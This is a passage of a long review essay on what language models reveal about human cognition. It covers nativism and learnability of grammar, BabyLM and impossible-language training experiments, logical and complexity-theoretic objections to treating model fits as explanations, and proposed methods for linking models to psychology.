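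The philosopher Jerry Fodor was just as pessimistic about general reasoning, which he called central cognition. He thought cognitive science could explain fairly self-contained systems, such as those that process sights and sounds, but in reasoning, anything a person knows may turn out to matter. If a friend is late for dinner, the reason could be the weather, a train strike or something you said last week, and there is no rule for deciding in advance where to look. His "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science" was that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

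Sripada argues that language models have changed the situation for both men's problems. A program that talks and reasons about almost anything shows at least one way a mechanism can do so. He grants that building something doesn't mean understanding it. But researchers can examine the inside of a working model, retrain it on different text, or damage parts of it and see what fails. They can do very little of this to a person.

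The existence proof is stronger for some parts of Chomsky's problem than for others. Chatbots routinely produce new and appropriate sentences, but it is less clear that their speech is free in his sense. A chatbot answers when prompted, and its answers vary because it draws words at random. A person who mentions the clown usually has a reason, such as wanting to make a friend laugh. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) expect AI agents to help with this part of the problem. An agent that has to complete a task may need goals, which would give it a reason to say one thing rather than another.

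Chatbots also didn't learn to converse from text alone. Gary Lupyan points out in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that models fresh from pretraining are "lousy conversationalists". The public ignored GPT-3, then was astonished by ChatGPT, a version with further training. It learned to talk appropriately partly from people who wrote example answers and ranked the program's attempts. Researchers can, however, use surprisal to measure a model's grasp of grammar straight after pretraining, so the evidence on what text alone can teach is mostly about grammar.

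### Convergence or inheritance

Sripada thinks the models offer at least an existence proof. He considers it more likely that models and people have arrived at some of the same principles, and he and Lewis argue for this at length in a 2026 manuscript. In the Mindscape interview, he lists effects that psychologists found in people decades ago and that also appear in models. One is trouble with nested clauses, as in "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran". Two others involve memory for lists. The first and last words are remembered better than those in the middle, and recalling a word brings the next one to mind more readily than the previous one.

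Sripada's most surprising example is visual search. People spot a green L among red Ls immediately, but they take longer when the other letters are red Ls and green Ts, because neither colour nor shape alone distinguishes the target. He says that models trained on both images and text have the same difficulty.

In *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Sutton describes work by Lewis and Sripada. Lewis predicts how long readers look at each word from patterns in how a transformer retrieves earlier words. Sripada studies conflict tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people see, for example, the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is the practised response, and naming the ink takes slower, more deliberate processing. Sripada finds a similar split in language models between automatic responses and deeper use of the prompt. He had assumed that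 evolution hard-wired this division into people, but he now thinks it can emerge from learning to predict.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies an argument like that from convergent evolution to modularity, the division of a mind into specialized parts. Octopuses and people evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests that such eyes are a good solution to a shared problem. Similarly, if a feature of human thought also emerges in systems that formed under different pressures, it may reflect a general principle of intelligence.

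Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they did not develop independently of people. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language contains abstractions that cultures have refined over generations, and that a powerful enough learner can recover from it many of the structures that support human thought. If so, models would inherit some of their resemblance to human thought from the text. Another source of resemblance is cognitive science itself, since Lewis notes that many of the core ideas behind neural networks came from that field.

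Inheritance explains some of Sripada's examples better than others. Writers avoid deeply nested clauses because readers find them hard, so such sentences are rare in the training text, and a model would probably predict them badly however it processed language. People hardly ever write down how long they took to find a green L, so the visual search effect is better evidence for shared principles, although it comes from models that also trained on images. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks on text without the relevant human habit and checking whether the effect remains.

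### The learnability argument

The most developed argument from language models concerns nativism, the view that people are born with specific knowledge or constraints, for example about grammar. Chomsky's best-known illustration is turning statements into questions. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could conclude that English moves the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "The man who is tall is happy" into the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, which requires grouping the words into phrases. Nativists hold that children settle on the correct rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler one.

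The general argument runs as follows:

1. Children learn the grammar of their language.
2. A learner without inborn constraints on grammar could not learn it from what children hear.
3. So children have inborn constraints on grammar.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that children learn grammar, so the conclusion depends on the claim that an unconstrained learner would fail. That claim was hard to test for decades because nobody could build a learner that came close to succeeding. Language models now write grammatical English, although their designers gave them no rules about phrases or clauses.

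Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, concludes that language models undermine strong claims for innateness. In an earlier version, he went further and said that they undermine "virtually every strong claim" proposed by Chomsky's school. He also considers the models theories of language in their own right, with their own representations of grammar and meaning.

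In 1957 Chomsky gave an influential reason to expect statistical learners to fail. He pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it is nonsense that nobody would have said before. A program that only counts which words follow which would find almost no examples of "colorless green" or "green ideas", so it would have no good way to tell this sentence from the same words in reverse order.

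A network trained on strings of words may end up representing phrases. Children learn from a stream of sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Futrell and Mahowald think many critics still assume that language models can represent only patterns in strings of words, and they call this mistake the "String Statistics Strawman".

The training method can determine whether a network learns a rule about phrases or one about word order. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which an older type of network learned to turn statements into questions using a rule about word order, as nativists would expect. In 2025, researchers used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule about phrases. The data therefore contained enough information to learn that rule, at least with a suitable training method.

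Futrell and Mahowald draw a more modest conclusion than Piantadosi. They don't think language models refute inborn biases, because every learner needs some bias to choose among the grammars that fit its data. They do think the biases could be softer and more general than Chomsky's school assumed. Bayes' rule makes the difference between hard and soft biases clear. Suppose a learner with data $D$ is choosing between a grammar $G_1$ based on phrases and a grammar $G_2$ based on word order:

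$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid D)}{P(G_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G_1)}{P(D \mid G_2)} \times \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

A hard constraint sets $P(G_2)$ to zero, so no amount of evidence could make the learner accept $G_2$. A soft bias might favour $G_1$ by 99 to 1. If the community spoke $G_2$, and each sentence were twice as probable under $G_2$ as under $G_1$, the learner would favour $G_2$ after seven sentences, because $2^7$ is 128, which is more than 99. Neural networks mostly have soft biases, which do not restrict them to learning language. Soft biases can still be inborn, and some could be specific to language, so the disagreement is as much about which kind of nativism is true as about whether any kind is.

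A network that learned grammar without inborn constraints would show that such learning is possible, but not how children do it. It would be a counterexample to the claim that learning grammar requires those constraints only if it learned from roughly the input a child gets and learned what the child learns. Chomsky's defenders deny that language models do either.

### Networks as stand-ins for theories

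In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), Imry Ziv, Roni Katzir and two colleagues propose using a language model as a stand-in for a theory, which doesn't require assuming that the model resembles a child. Suppose a psychologist believes that children learn grammar with a general-purpose learning mechanism and no special bias toward human languages. Nobody has specified that theory in enough detail to run it on a million sentences. But researchers can train a neural network, which is a different general-purpose learner, on those sentences, and its results give some idea of what the theory would predict.

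The researchers list two questions that such a stand-in can help answer. The first is whether a learner without linguistic bias could acquire a given pattern from a given body of text. The second is whether it would find patterns that occur in human languages easier to learn than patterns that do not. The second question bears on another nativist argument, which is based on the world's languages. If no known language forms questions by reversing the sentence, one explanation is that people are born unable, or at least disinclined, to learn such a rule.

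The method depends on how well the network matches the theory it stands in for. A better general-purpose learner might succeed where a network fails to learn a pattern, and if the network does learn it, critics can ask whether its design contained a helpful bias. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, call such networks "relatively unbiased" and acknowledge that others dispute even that. The researchers who proposed the method consider the help that current models give "quite limited".

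### A child's share of words

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, answer Piantadosi mainly by pointing to the amount of data. People learn to speak from several orders of magnitude fewer words than a large language model gets, and Chomsky originally wanted to explain how they do this. A model that learns language from far more text does not show that a child could learn it from so little without inborn help.

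Language models train on far more words than a child hears. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely, but five million words a year is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, a person would hear 10 million words by age two and 100 million by age 20. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train current models on trillions of words. Hearing one trillion words at the child's rate would take 200,000 years.

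The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to close this gap. One track limits the training text to 10 million words and another to 100 million. The challenge tests the networks' grammar with benchmarks such as BLiMP, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This avoids asking questions about grammar, which pretrained networks answer poorly.

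In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on BabyLM text altered so that a separate marker after each verb shows whether the verb is singular or plural. They then gave the network two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. While the network processed the singular opening, they replaced one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from the plural opening.

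If the network stored the subject's number in that vector, the swap should make it predict a plural marker. After about 1,500 training steps, the right swap did this almost every time. In the early layers, the information was at the subject's position, and after about the third layer it had moved to the last word before the marker. The network had therefore learned a specific mechanism for agreement from a small amount of text. But the verb came straight after its subject in these test sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could find the right subject across a long intervening clause, the kind of case nativists care about.

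Syntactic islands are a harder case. English allows "What did Mary say that John bought?" but not "What did Mary believe the claim that John bought?" Phrases such as "the claim that John bought" are called islands because a question word can't be moved out of them. Ziv, Lan and Chemla cite evidence that language models don't match people on islands, while other researchers have used models to argue that such patterns can be learned. The models' success on ordinary grammatical agreement doesn't settle this dispute.

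Child-sized training is also less childlike than it sounds, for several reasons:

- The organizers' first training texts contained only 39% developmentally plausible material, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.
- The standard rules allow ten passes through the text, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains. A network in the larger track can therefore process a billion words in total, or 200 years of listening at the rate above.
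- The winner of one part of the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words. Networks of this kind can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a listener has not yet heard the rest of the sentence.

Other differences favour the child. van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, lists what a child has besides words: sight, touch, movement and the responses of parents. A network that learns a rule from text alone does so without any of these, which makes its success more impressive and may partly explain why it needs so many words. A child who hears "the dogs bark" while watching two dogs gets a hint about plurals that a network can get only from more text.

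*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a network has little data, what it learns depends heavily on its design, its starting weights and how it adjusts them. Unless there are independent reasons to think that people have similar biases, the results may reflect the network more than English. This is a serious objection to treating the network as a model of a child. It matters less for the learnability argument, which requires only a learner whose biases are not about grammar, whether or not children share them.

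Children and networks also learn differently. In research that van Dijk describes, a word's frequency had more influence on when language models learned it than on when children did, though both took longer to learn words that appeared in long utterances. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal linguistic theory still explains the course of children's learning better than language models do. Piantadosi's claim that language models are themselves theories of language is vulnerable to this criticism, but a bare existence proof of what a network can learn from text is not, because it doesn't depend on the order in which children learn things.

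Researchers can control all the text used to train a small network, which may be the most useful thing about such networks. They can easily delete a particular kind of sentence from the training text, whereas nobody can raise a child without exposure to it. Van Dijk gives the example of removing every sentence with three nested clauses and then testing whether the network still makes verbs agree with their subjects in such sentences. If it does, the rule can be learned from simpler examples. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train such a network at home costs about 36 cents.

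So far, small networks have weakened the claim that basic grammar can't be learned from a modest amount of text. They have not overturned the same claim about rarer and subtler patterns, which were always the better examples for nativists.

### Languages that people do not speak

Chomsky objects that language models learn too much. In a 2023 essay for *The New York Times*, he and two co-authors wrote that the models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language breaks a rule that all human languages follow. For example, human grammars don't seem to count words, so a language that marked a verb as plural by adding a syllable exactly four words later would count as impossible. If a model learns such a language as easily as English, Chomsky argues, it cannot help explain why human languages are the way they are.

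This objection doesn't save the learnability argument, because a network that could learn anything would be an especially clear case of learning English without inborn constraints on grammar. The objection does defend the nativist argument from the world's languages. If a general-purpose learner learned human languages more easily than impossible ones, that argument would weaken too, because we could explain without inborn grammar why the impossible languages don't exist.

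Kallini and colleagues found that Chomsky and his allies cited only one experimental paper in support of his claim, and it was about an older kind of network. They therefore made impossible languages by rearranging the BabyLM text and trained GPT-2 on each from scratch, repeating the training five times per language with different random starting points. The table shows what some of their rules do to the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so the shuffles can separate its parts.

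| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local shuffle | Reorder each group of three tokens in the same way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Put every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Full reversal | Reverse the sentence (and a marker placed in it at random) | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Word hop | Put the verb's number marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf (singular) . |

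They measured how well each network had learned its language by its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity is another way of expressing average surprisal:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{average surprisal}}$$

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A network with an average surprisal of 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32, so its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens.

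English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Perplexity was highest for a language that put every sentence into a new random order, followed by languages whose scrambled order depended only on the length of the sentence. Local shuffles came next, with lower perplexity for smaller groups. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the differences for the hopping languages were tiny.

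The result for random order is the least informative. The nine different tokens of the example sentence can stand in 362,880 orders, so a random order can add as much as 18.5 bits of surprisal that no learner could avoid. The other rearrangements are fairer tests because anyone who knows the rule can undo them. A sentence's total surprisal is the same in whatever order one reads it, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English and on English backwards. If GPT-2 does worse on the rearranged text, the cause is in GPT-2 rather than in the text.

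For the hopping languages, Kallini and colleagues measured surprisal at the marker itself. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, less well when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later. But it still learned the counting rules, using the same internal mechanism as for the more English-like version. So GPT-2 had a mild bias toward natural rules, whereas Chomsky holds that people cannot learn unnatural ones.

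Kallini and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. This may help both a model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones and a person who has to understand speech as it arrives. It would also explain why scrambling a whole sentence did so much damage, while reversing it, which keeps neighbouring words together, did so little.

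Ziv, Lan and Chemla repeated the test on a larger scale in October 2025 and got a different answer. They used Wikipedia text in nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, which gave 54 comparisons, and trained GPT-2 from scratch on 90 million tokens at a time. Every 100 training batches, they recorded the perplexity for the real language, $B_i$, and for its impossible twin, $M_i$. They then averaged the difference over the $N$ measurements:

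$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(B_i - M_i)$$

A negative number means the real language was easier. If the real language had a perplexity of 50 and its twin 60 at every point, the mean error would be −10.

The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons. Fifty-four tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 89% of the time, so the result is consistent with GPT-2 having no preference. In most cases, the two learning curves almost coincided. The differences between languages were much larger than the differences between a language and its impossible variants. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than any impossible version of the other seven languages.

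The total hides large differences between the alterations. When the team swapped neighbouring words, the real language was easier in 8 of 9 cases. When they reversed whole sentences or switched only the first and third words, it was easier in just 2 of 9 cases each. Across the other three alterations, it was easier in 16 of 27. Counting cases also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Switching two words leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so it added little difficulty for the network.

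Locality explains part of this pattern, since a reversed sentence keeps its neighbours together. It doesn't explain why neighbour swaps produced a more consistent result than scrambling the whole sentence, even though scrambling separates related words much more. The extra languages weren't the only reason for the disagreement. Even in English, Ziv and colleagues found the reversed text easier than the normal text, while Kallini and colleagues had found it slightly harder. The teams used different texts and different schedules for adjusting the weights. Ziv and colleagues also treated each word as one token, whereas Kallini and colleagues had split words into parts.

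Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could reverse the order of the curves, but they argue that a sound measure of how easy a language is to learn shouldn't depend on them so heavily. If the result depends on the training schedule, we can't learn much about general-purpose learners from either Kallini's positive result or Ziv's negative one. Both teams also tested only GPT-2, a 2019 model, and larger models may behave differently.

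Other researchers doubt that the languages test the right thing. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues never compared an impossible language with one whose rule depends on phrases. In their English-like control, the marker comes directly after the verb, and a learner can master that rule without knowing anything about phrases. A better comparison might put the marker at the end of the phrase that follows the verb. If a network learned this rule more easily than one that puts the marker four words after the verb, it would share the bias that nativists attribute to children.

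People may be able to learn impossible languages. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers an invented version of Italian with rules that depended on word positions. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned it about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that the brain used different regions for the two kinds of rule. If both descriptions are right, accuracy and speed of learning may not reveal the boundary between possible and impossible languages in people, and learning curves may not reveal it in networks.

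## The case against: why a working model may explain nothing

Some critics argue that even if a generative model gave the same answers as people on every test, and made the same mistakes, we still wouldn't know whether people think the way the model works. For that reason, they think most of the disagreements so far, about how closely models match people on distorted photographs or invented languages, matter much less than they seem to.

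### What a match leaves open

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put this objection in logical form. They examined how researchers who model the brain with neural networks argue in print. For some model M, the argument they object to runs as follows:

1. If the mind works like M, then M will match human behaviour.
2. M matches human behaviour.
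3. So the mind works like M.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. If a shop has gone out of business, its door will be locked, but the door may be locked just because it is Sunday.

The argument would be valid if its first premise were reversed to say that if M matches human behaviour, the mind works like M. Guest and Martin think that much of the field relies on this reversed premise without stating it. To explain why it is false, they describe two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the right time, but one is driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. You couldn't learn to repair one by opening up the other. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability. GPT-2 and Pythia are a real example, since their word predictions agreed closely but developed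 differently from layer to layer.

Guest and Martin also point out that hardly anyone applies the reversed premise consistently. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, but a network labels it a gibbon. If matching people meant working like them, a mistake that people wouldn't make should count against the claim that the network matched them. Yet researchers who count the network's successes as support for it as a theory of the mind usually treat such a mistake as only an engineering problem, to be fixed with different training or an extra component.

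### When a good fit is evidence

Taken alone, the logical objection rules out too much, because scientists routinely argue for a theory by showing that it fits the evidence. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that Africa and South America had once been joined. Their coastlines fit together, but that could have been a coincidence. Wegener also found that rock formations and fossils matched across the ocean. He compared this to fitting a torn newspaper together by its edges and then finding that the lines of print run straight across the tear.

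Wegener's argument was an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, so the form can't be what makes an argument from fit bad. What matters is how likely the fit would be if the explanation were wrong. If $H$ is the hypothesis that people and a model share a mechanism, Bayes' rule says that a match multiplies the odds of $H$ by

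$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid H)}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose you give $H$ a 10% chance, and a match would occur 90% of the time if $H$ were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The match raises the probability of $H$ only to about 14%. If a match would occur just 2% of the time without a shared mechanism, the same match raises it to 83%. (All these figures are invented.)

For language models, the denominator of the ratio is often large. Developers train them to reproduce what people write, so we should expect them to match people on many tasks however they work inside. Correlations can also be spurious. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary tale from 2021 in which the activity of neurons in mouse brains correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. A match is stronger evidence when it involves something strange that the training text barely mentions, which is why Sripada's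 visual search effect was better evidence than trouble with nested clauses.

Guest and Martin also worry that abduction works only if there are some good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that their field doesn't have any yet. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If you measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you know it for every sample, but measuring one piece of wax won't let you infer much about other waxes. The inference works for elements because we already know that they are uniform. We don't know anything comparable about networks and brains that would let us carry over a finding from one to the other, and a match between them can't supply that knowledge.

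### The intractability argument

Other critics doubt that the match will ever be close. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic amount would be enough.

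They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. From these she has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that responds as a person might. The program doesn't have to be good. With a reasonable chance of success, her method only has to find one that does slightly better than random guessing:

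$$P(\text{response is human-like}) \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

The situations, each of size $n$, come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. There are $b$ available behaviours, and a person might show $h$ of them in a given situation. If $b$ is 100 and $h$ is 5, choosing at random would be right 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be tiny. With $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n^2$, a success rate of 5.01% would be enough.

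The proof that even this is too hard starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that theorists had already shown to be intractable on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

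Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour, and you gave it the labelled strings instead. If a perfect short program existed for those strings, her method would find one that beats chance. If none existed, whatever short program it returned would do no better than chance. You could tell which case you were in by testing the program on new strings. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so she can't have such a method.

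Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", and that believing it captures something deep about human thought distorts our picture of ourselves. They don't deny that the mind is a kind of computer. They want cognitive scientists to return to using AI as a source of concepts, formal models and proofs for building theories. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the warning to psychologists in June 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release for the article, van Rooij says that AI companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

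Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof doesn't establish this. He noticed that the mathematics stays the same if you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine could learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

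He traces the error to the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human situations and behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including some that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour, such as data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Dr. Ingenia's method might work on human data but fail on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the argument fails at the step that substitutes those strings for human data.

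Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person choosing a chess move almost always picks a legal one. A learner whose built-in biases suit this structure may succeed where a general-purpose learner would fail, just as the first successful ImageNet classifiers had a design suited to photographs. Children seem to be such learners, since they come to behave like other people in about two decades, presumably because they start with suitable biases.

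Guerzhoy considers one way to repair the proof, which is to assume that people can carry out any algorithm, so that their behaviour would include unlearnable patterns. He doubts that people can do this in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the written steps make the pattern easier to learn. Some human behaviour can't be predicted from examples, such as the messages a person produces with a secret random code, but we would learn nothing interesting about minds from a machine's failure to predict those. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, that human-like AI is achievable.

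I think Guerzhoy is right about the proof, and the ImageNet example is hard to get around.

The theorem shows that no method can learn everything, but it leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour. The logical objection doesn't depend on the theorem. Even if human-like AI turned out to be easy to build, it could still produce human behaviour through a different mechanism from the mind's, like the clock with the microchip.

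### Whose intelligence is it?

Critics who say language models aren't minds still have to explain why the models seem so clever. Two of these critics give much the same answer, that the cleverness comes from people.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive labour. Examples include using an abacus in place of mental arithmetic and an alarm clock in place of a knocker-upper, who woke factory workers by tapping on their windows. The technology can harm people's thinking, improve it or leave it about the same. Guest argues that hiding the human role distorts cognitive science. A psychologist who forgets the people who wrote a chatbot's training text and those who rated its answers may credit the program with their work.

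This definition is too broad to help us identify which artefacts are informative about the mind. But the alarm clock illustrates her point well. It completely took over the knocker-upper's job, yet nobody learned anything from it about how knocker-uppers woke themselves up.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that large models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. She thinks it makes as little sense to ask whether a language model is intelligent as to ask whether a library is intelligent or knows more than a librarian.

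Her argument depends on a distinction between imitation, which passes on what others know, and innovation, which requires finding out something new about the world. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described experiments that test it. In one, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot, which has a round base to trace, and a stove, which is no use. The models were good at identifying which objects belong together, but they chose the teapot less reliably than the children and adults did.

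Another experiment used a machine that lights up when the right object, or sometimes the right combination of objects, is placed on it. Young children worked out the rule by trying things, while language models struggled to infer it even from descriptions of what happened.

In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) returned to the subject with stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. The stone soup story fits the cultural-technology view especially well. In the folktale, travellers promise to make soup from only a stone and water, but the villagers contribute all the vegetables.

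The distinction has held up better than the experiments, which tested models from 2023 and earlier. One model's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. Reasoning models also do more than imitate, because they learn from the results of their own attempts, and AI has since contributed to breakthroughs in mathematics that no library contained. Gopnik could reply that developers still choose the problems and provide the checks on the answers, whereas a child given an unfamiliar machine decides for herself what to try.

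Even if she is right, psychologists can still learn from cultural technologies. They can use a model trained on text to find out what the text contains, including habits of thought that its writers never described. Her view is a much stronger objection to the idea that models and people arrived at the same principles independently.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is mainly concerned with how badly researchers test AI models. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and says we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume human-like thinking either.

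Mitchell's favourite warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recounts how an official investigation in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran controlled tests and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

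Research on babies has needed the same suspicion. A 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original researchers disputed this, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

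A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on analogy problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and several GPT models versions of these problems that used a reordered alphabet or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as on the original problems, but the models did substantially worse. What the models had learned was more closely tied to the familiar alphabet than what people had learned.

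Mitchell's group also tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. The solver had to produce the new grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea.

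This result is useful because measuring accuracy alone would have missed it. But 70% hardly suggests an alien mechanism, and neither people nor models necessarily use the rule they state. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, Mitchell's 2026 article on these two cases, recommends testing for robustness and for how a system solves a task, which is good advice whether or not the mechanisms turn out to be non-human.

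### Four stages from fit to explanation

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, accept most of these criticisms but think models can still help explain the mind under certain conditions. They divide the work into four stages and illustrate them with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing shape that completes the pattern in a grid.

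The first stage is to adapt the task so that the model and people do equivalent things. The 2023 paper that Mitchell and Lewis re-examined had turned Raven's pictures into digits for the attributes of each shape. In a simple invented example, the first digit stands for the kind of shape and the second for its size:

$$\begin{matrix} [1\;\;4] & [1\;\;5] & [1\;\;6] \\ [2\;\;4] & [2\;\;5] & [2\;\;6] \\ [3\;\;4] & [3\;\;5] & [\;\;?\;\;] \end{matrix}$$

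The answer is [3 6]. The digits preserve the relations between the shapes, but converting the shapes to digits also completes part of the task. Someone looking at the pictures has to work out which features matter (size but not shading, for example), while the digits include only those features. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) instead recommends moving toward models that do more of the task that the natural system does.

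In the second stage, researchers state a linking hypothesis. Shah and colleagues discuss four common types, and each would measure something different on a digit matrix.

| Linking hypothesis | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Which answer the model chooses | Small changes of wording can change the answer |
| Surprisal | Whether the right answer has lower surprisal than the others | Estimates differ between models and with context |
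| Similarity | Whether the model's internal vectors encode the relations | Results depend on the layer and the measure of distance |
| Process trace | Whether harder problems produce longer written reasoning | The written steps may not be what produced the answer |

A model can look human-like by one of these measures and not by another. Shah and colleagues therefore treat a match as a fact about the combination of a model and a linking hypothesis, and recommend trying several linking hypotheses.

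The third stage compares the model's results with people's, and averages can mislead. Suppose people solve 95% of the matrices with one rule and 55% of those with three, while a model solves 75% of each. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds, the averages are identical, but the model doesn't show the effect of difficulty that the test was designed to reveal. Averaging over people causes a similar problem. If half of them use one strategy and half use another, a model that matches the average may not resemble any of them.

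A model that passes all three stages is still only an existence proof. In the fourth stage, researchers compare it with other models and with altered versions of itself. They might change its design, size or training, or disable one component, to see whether the human-like pattern remains. If the pattern disappears without a component, that component is at least a candidate for explaining it; otherwise, people's results give no reason to think that they have anything like that component.

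This is more informative than one good fit because testing models that lack the mechanism you have in mind helps you estimate how often a match would occur without it, which is the bottom half of the ratio above. Research on image generators followed the same course. Imagen's human-like errors seemed to be evidence for generation until blurred pictures produced errors at least as human-like in a model that generates nothing.

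Altering a model can also produce predictions about people. Suppose that disabling a component that keeps track of several rules at once made a model fail only on the three-rule matrices. If people rely on a similar component, they should do worse on the same problems while trying to remember a phone number. A psychologist could easily test this, and the result could contradict the theory.

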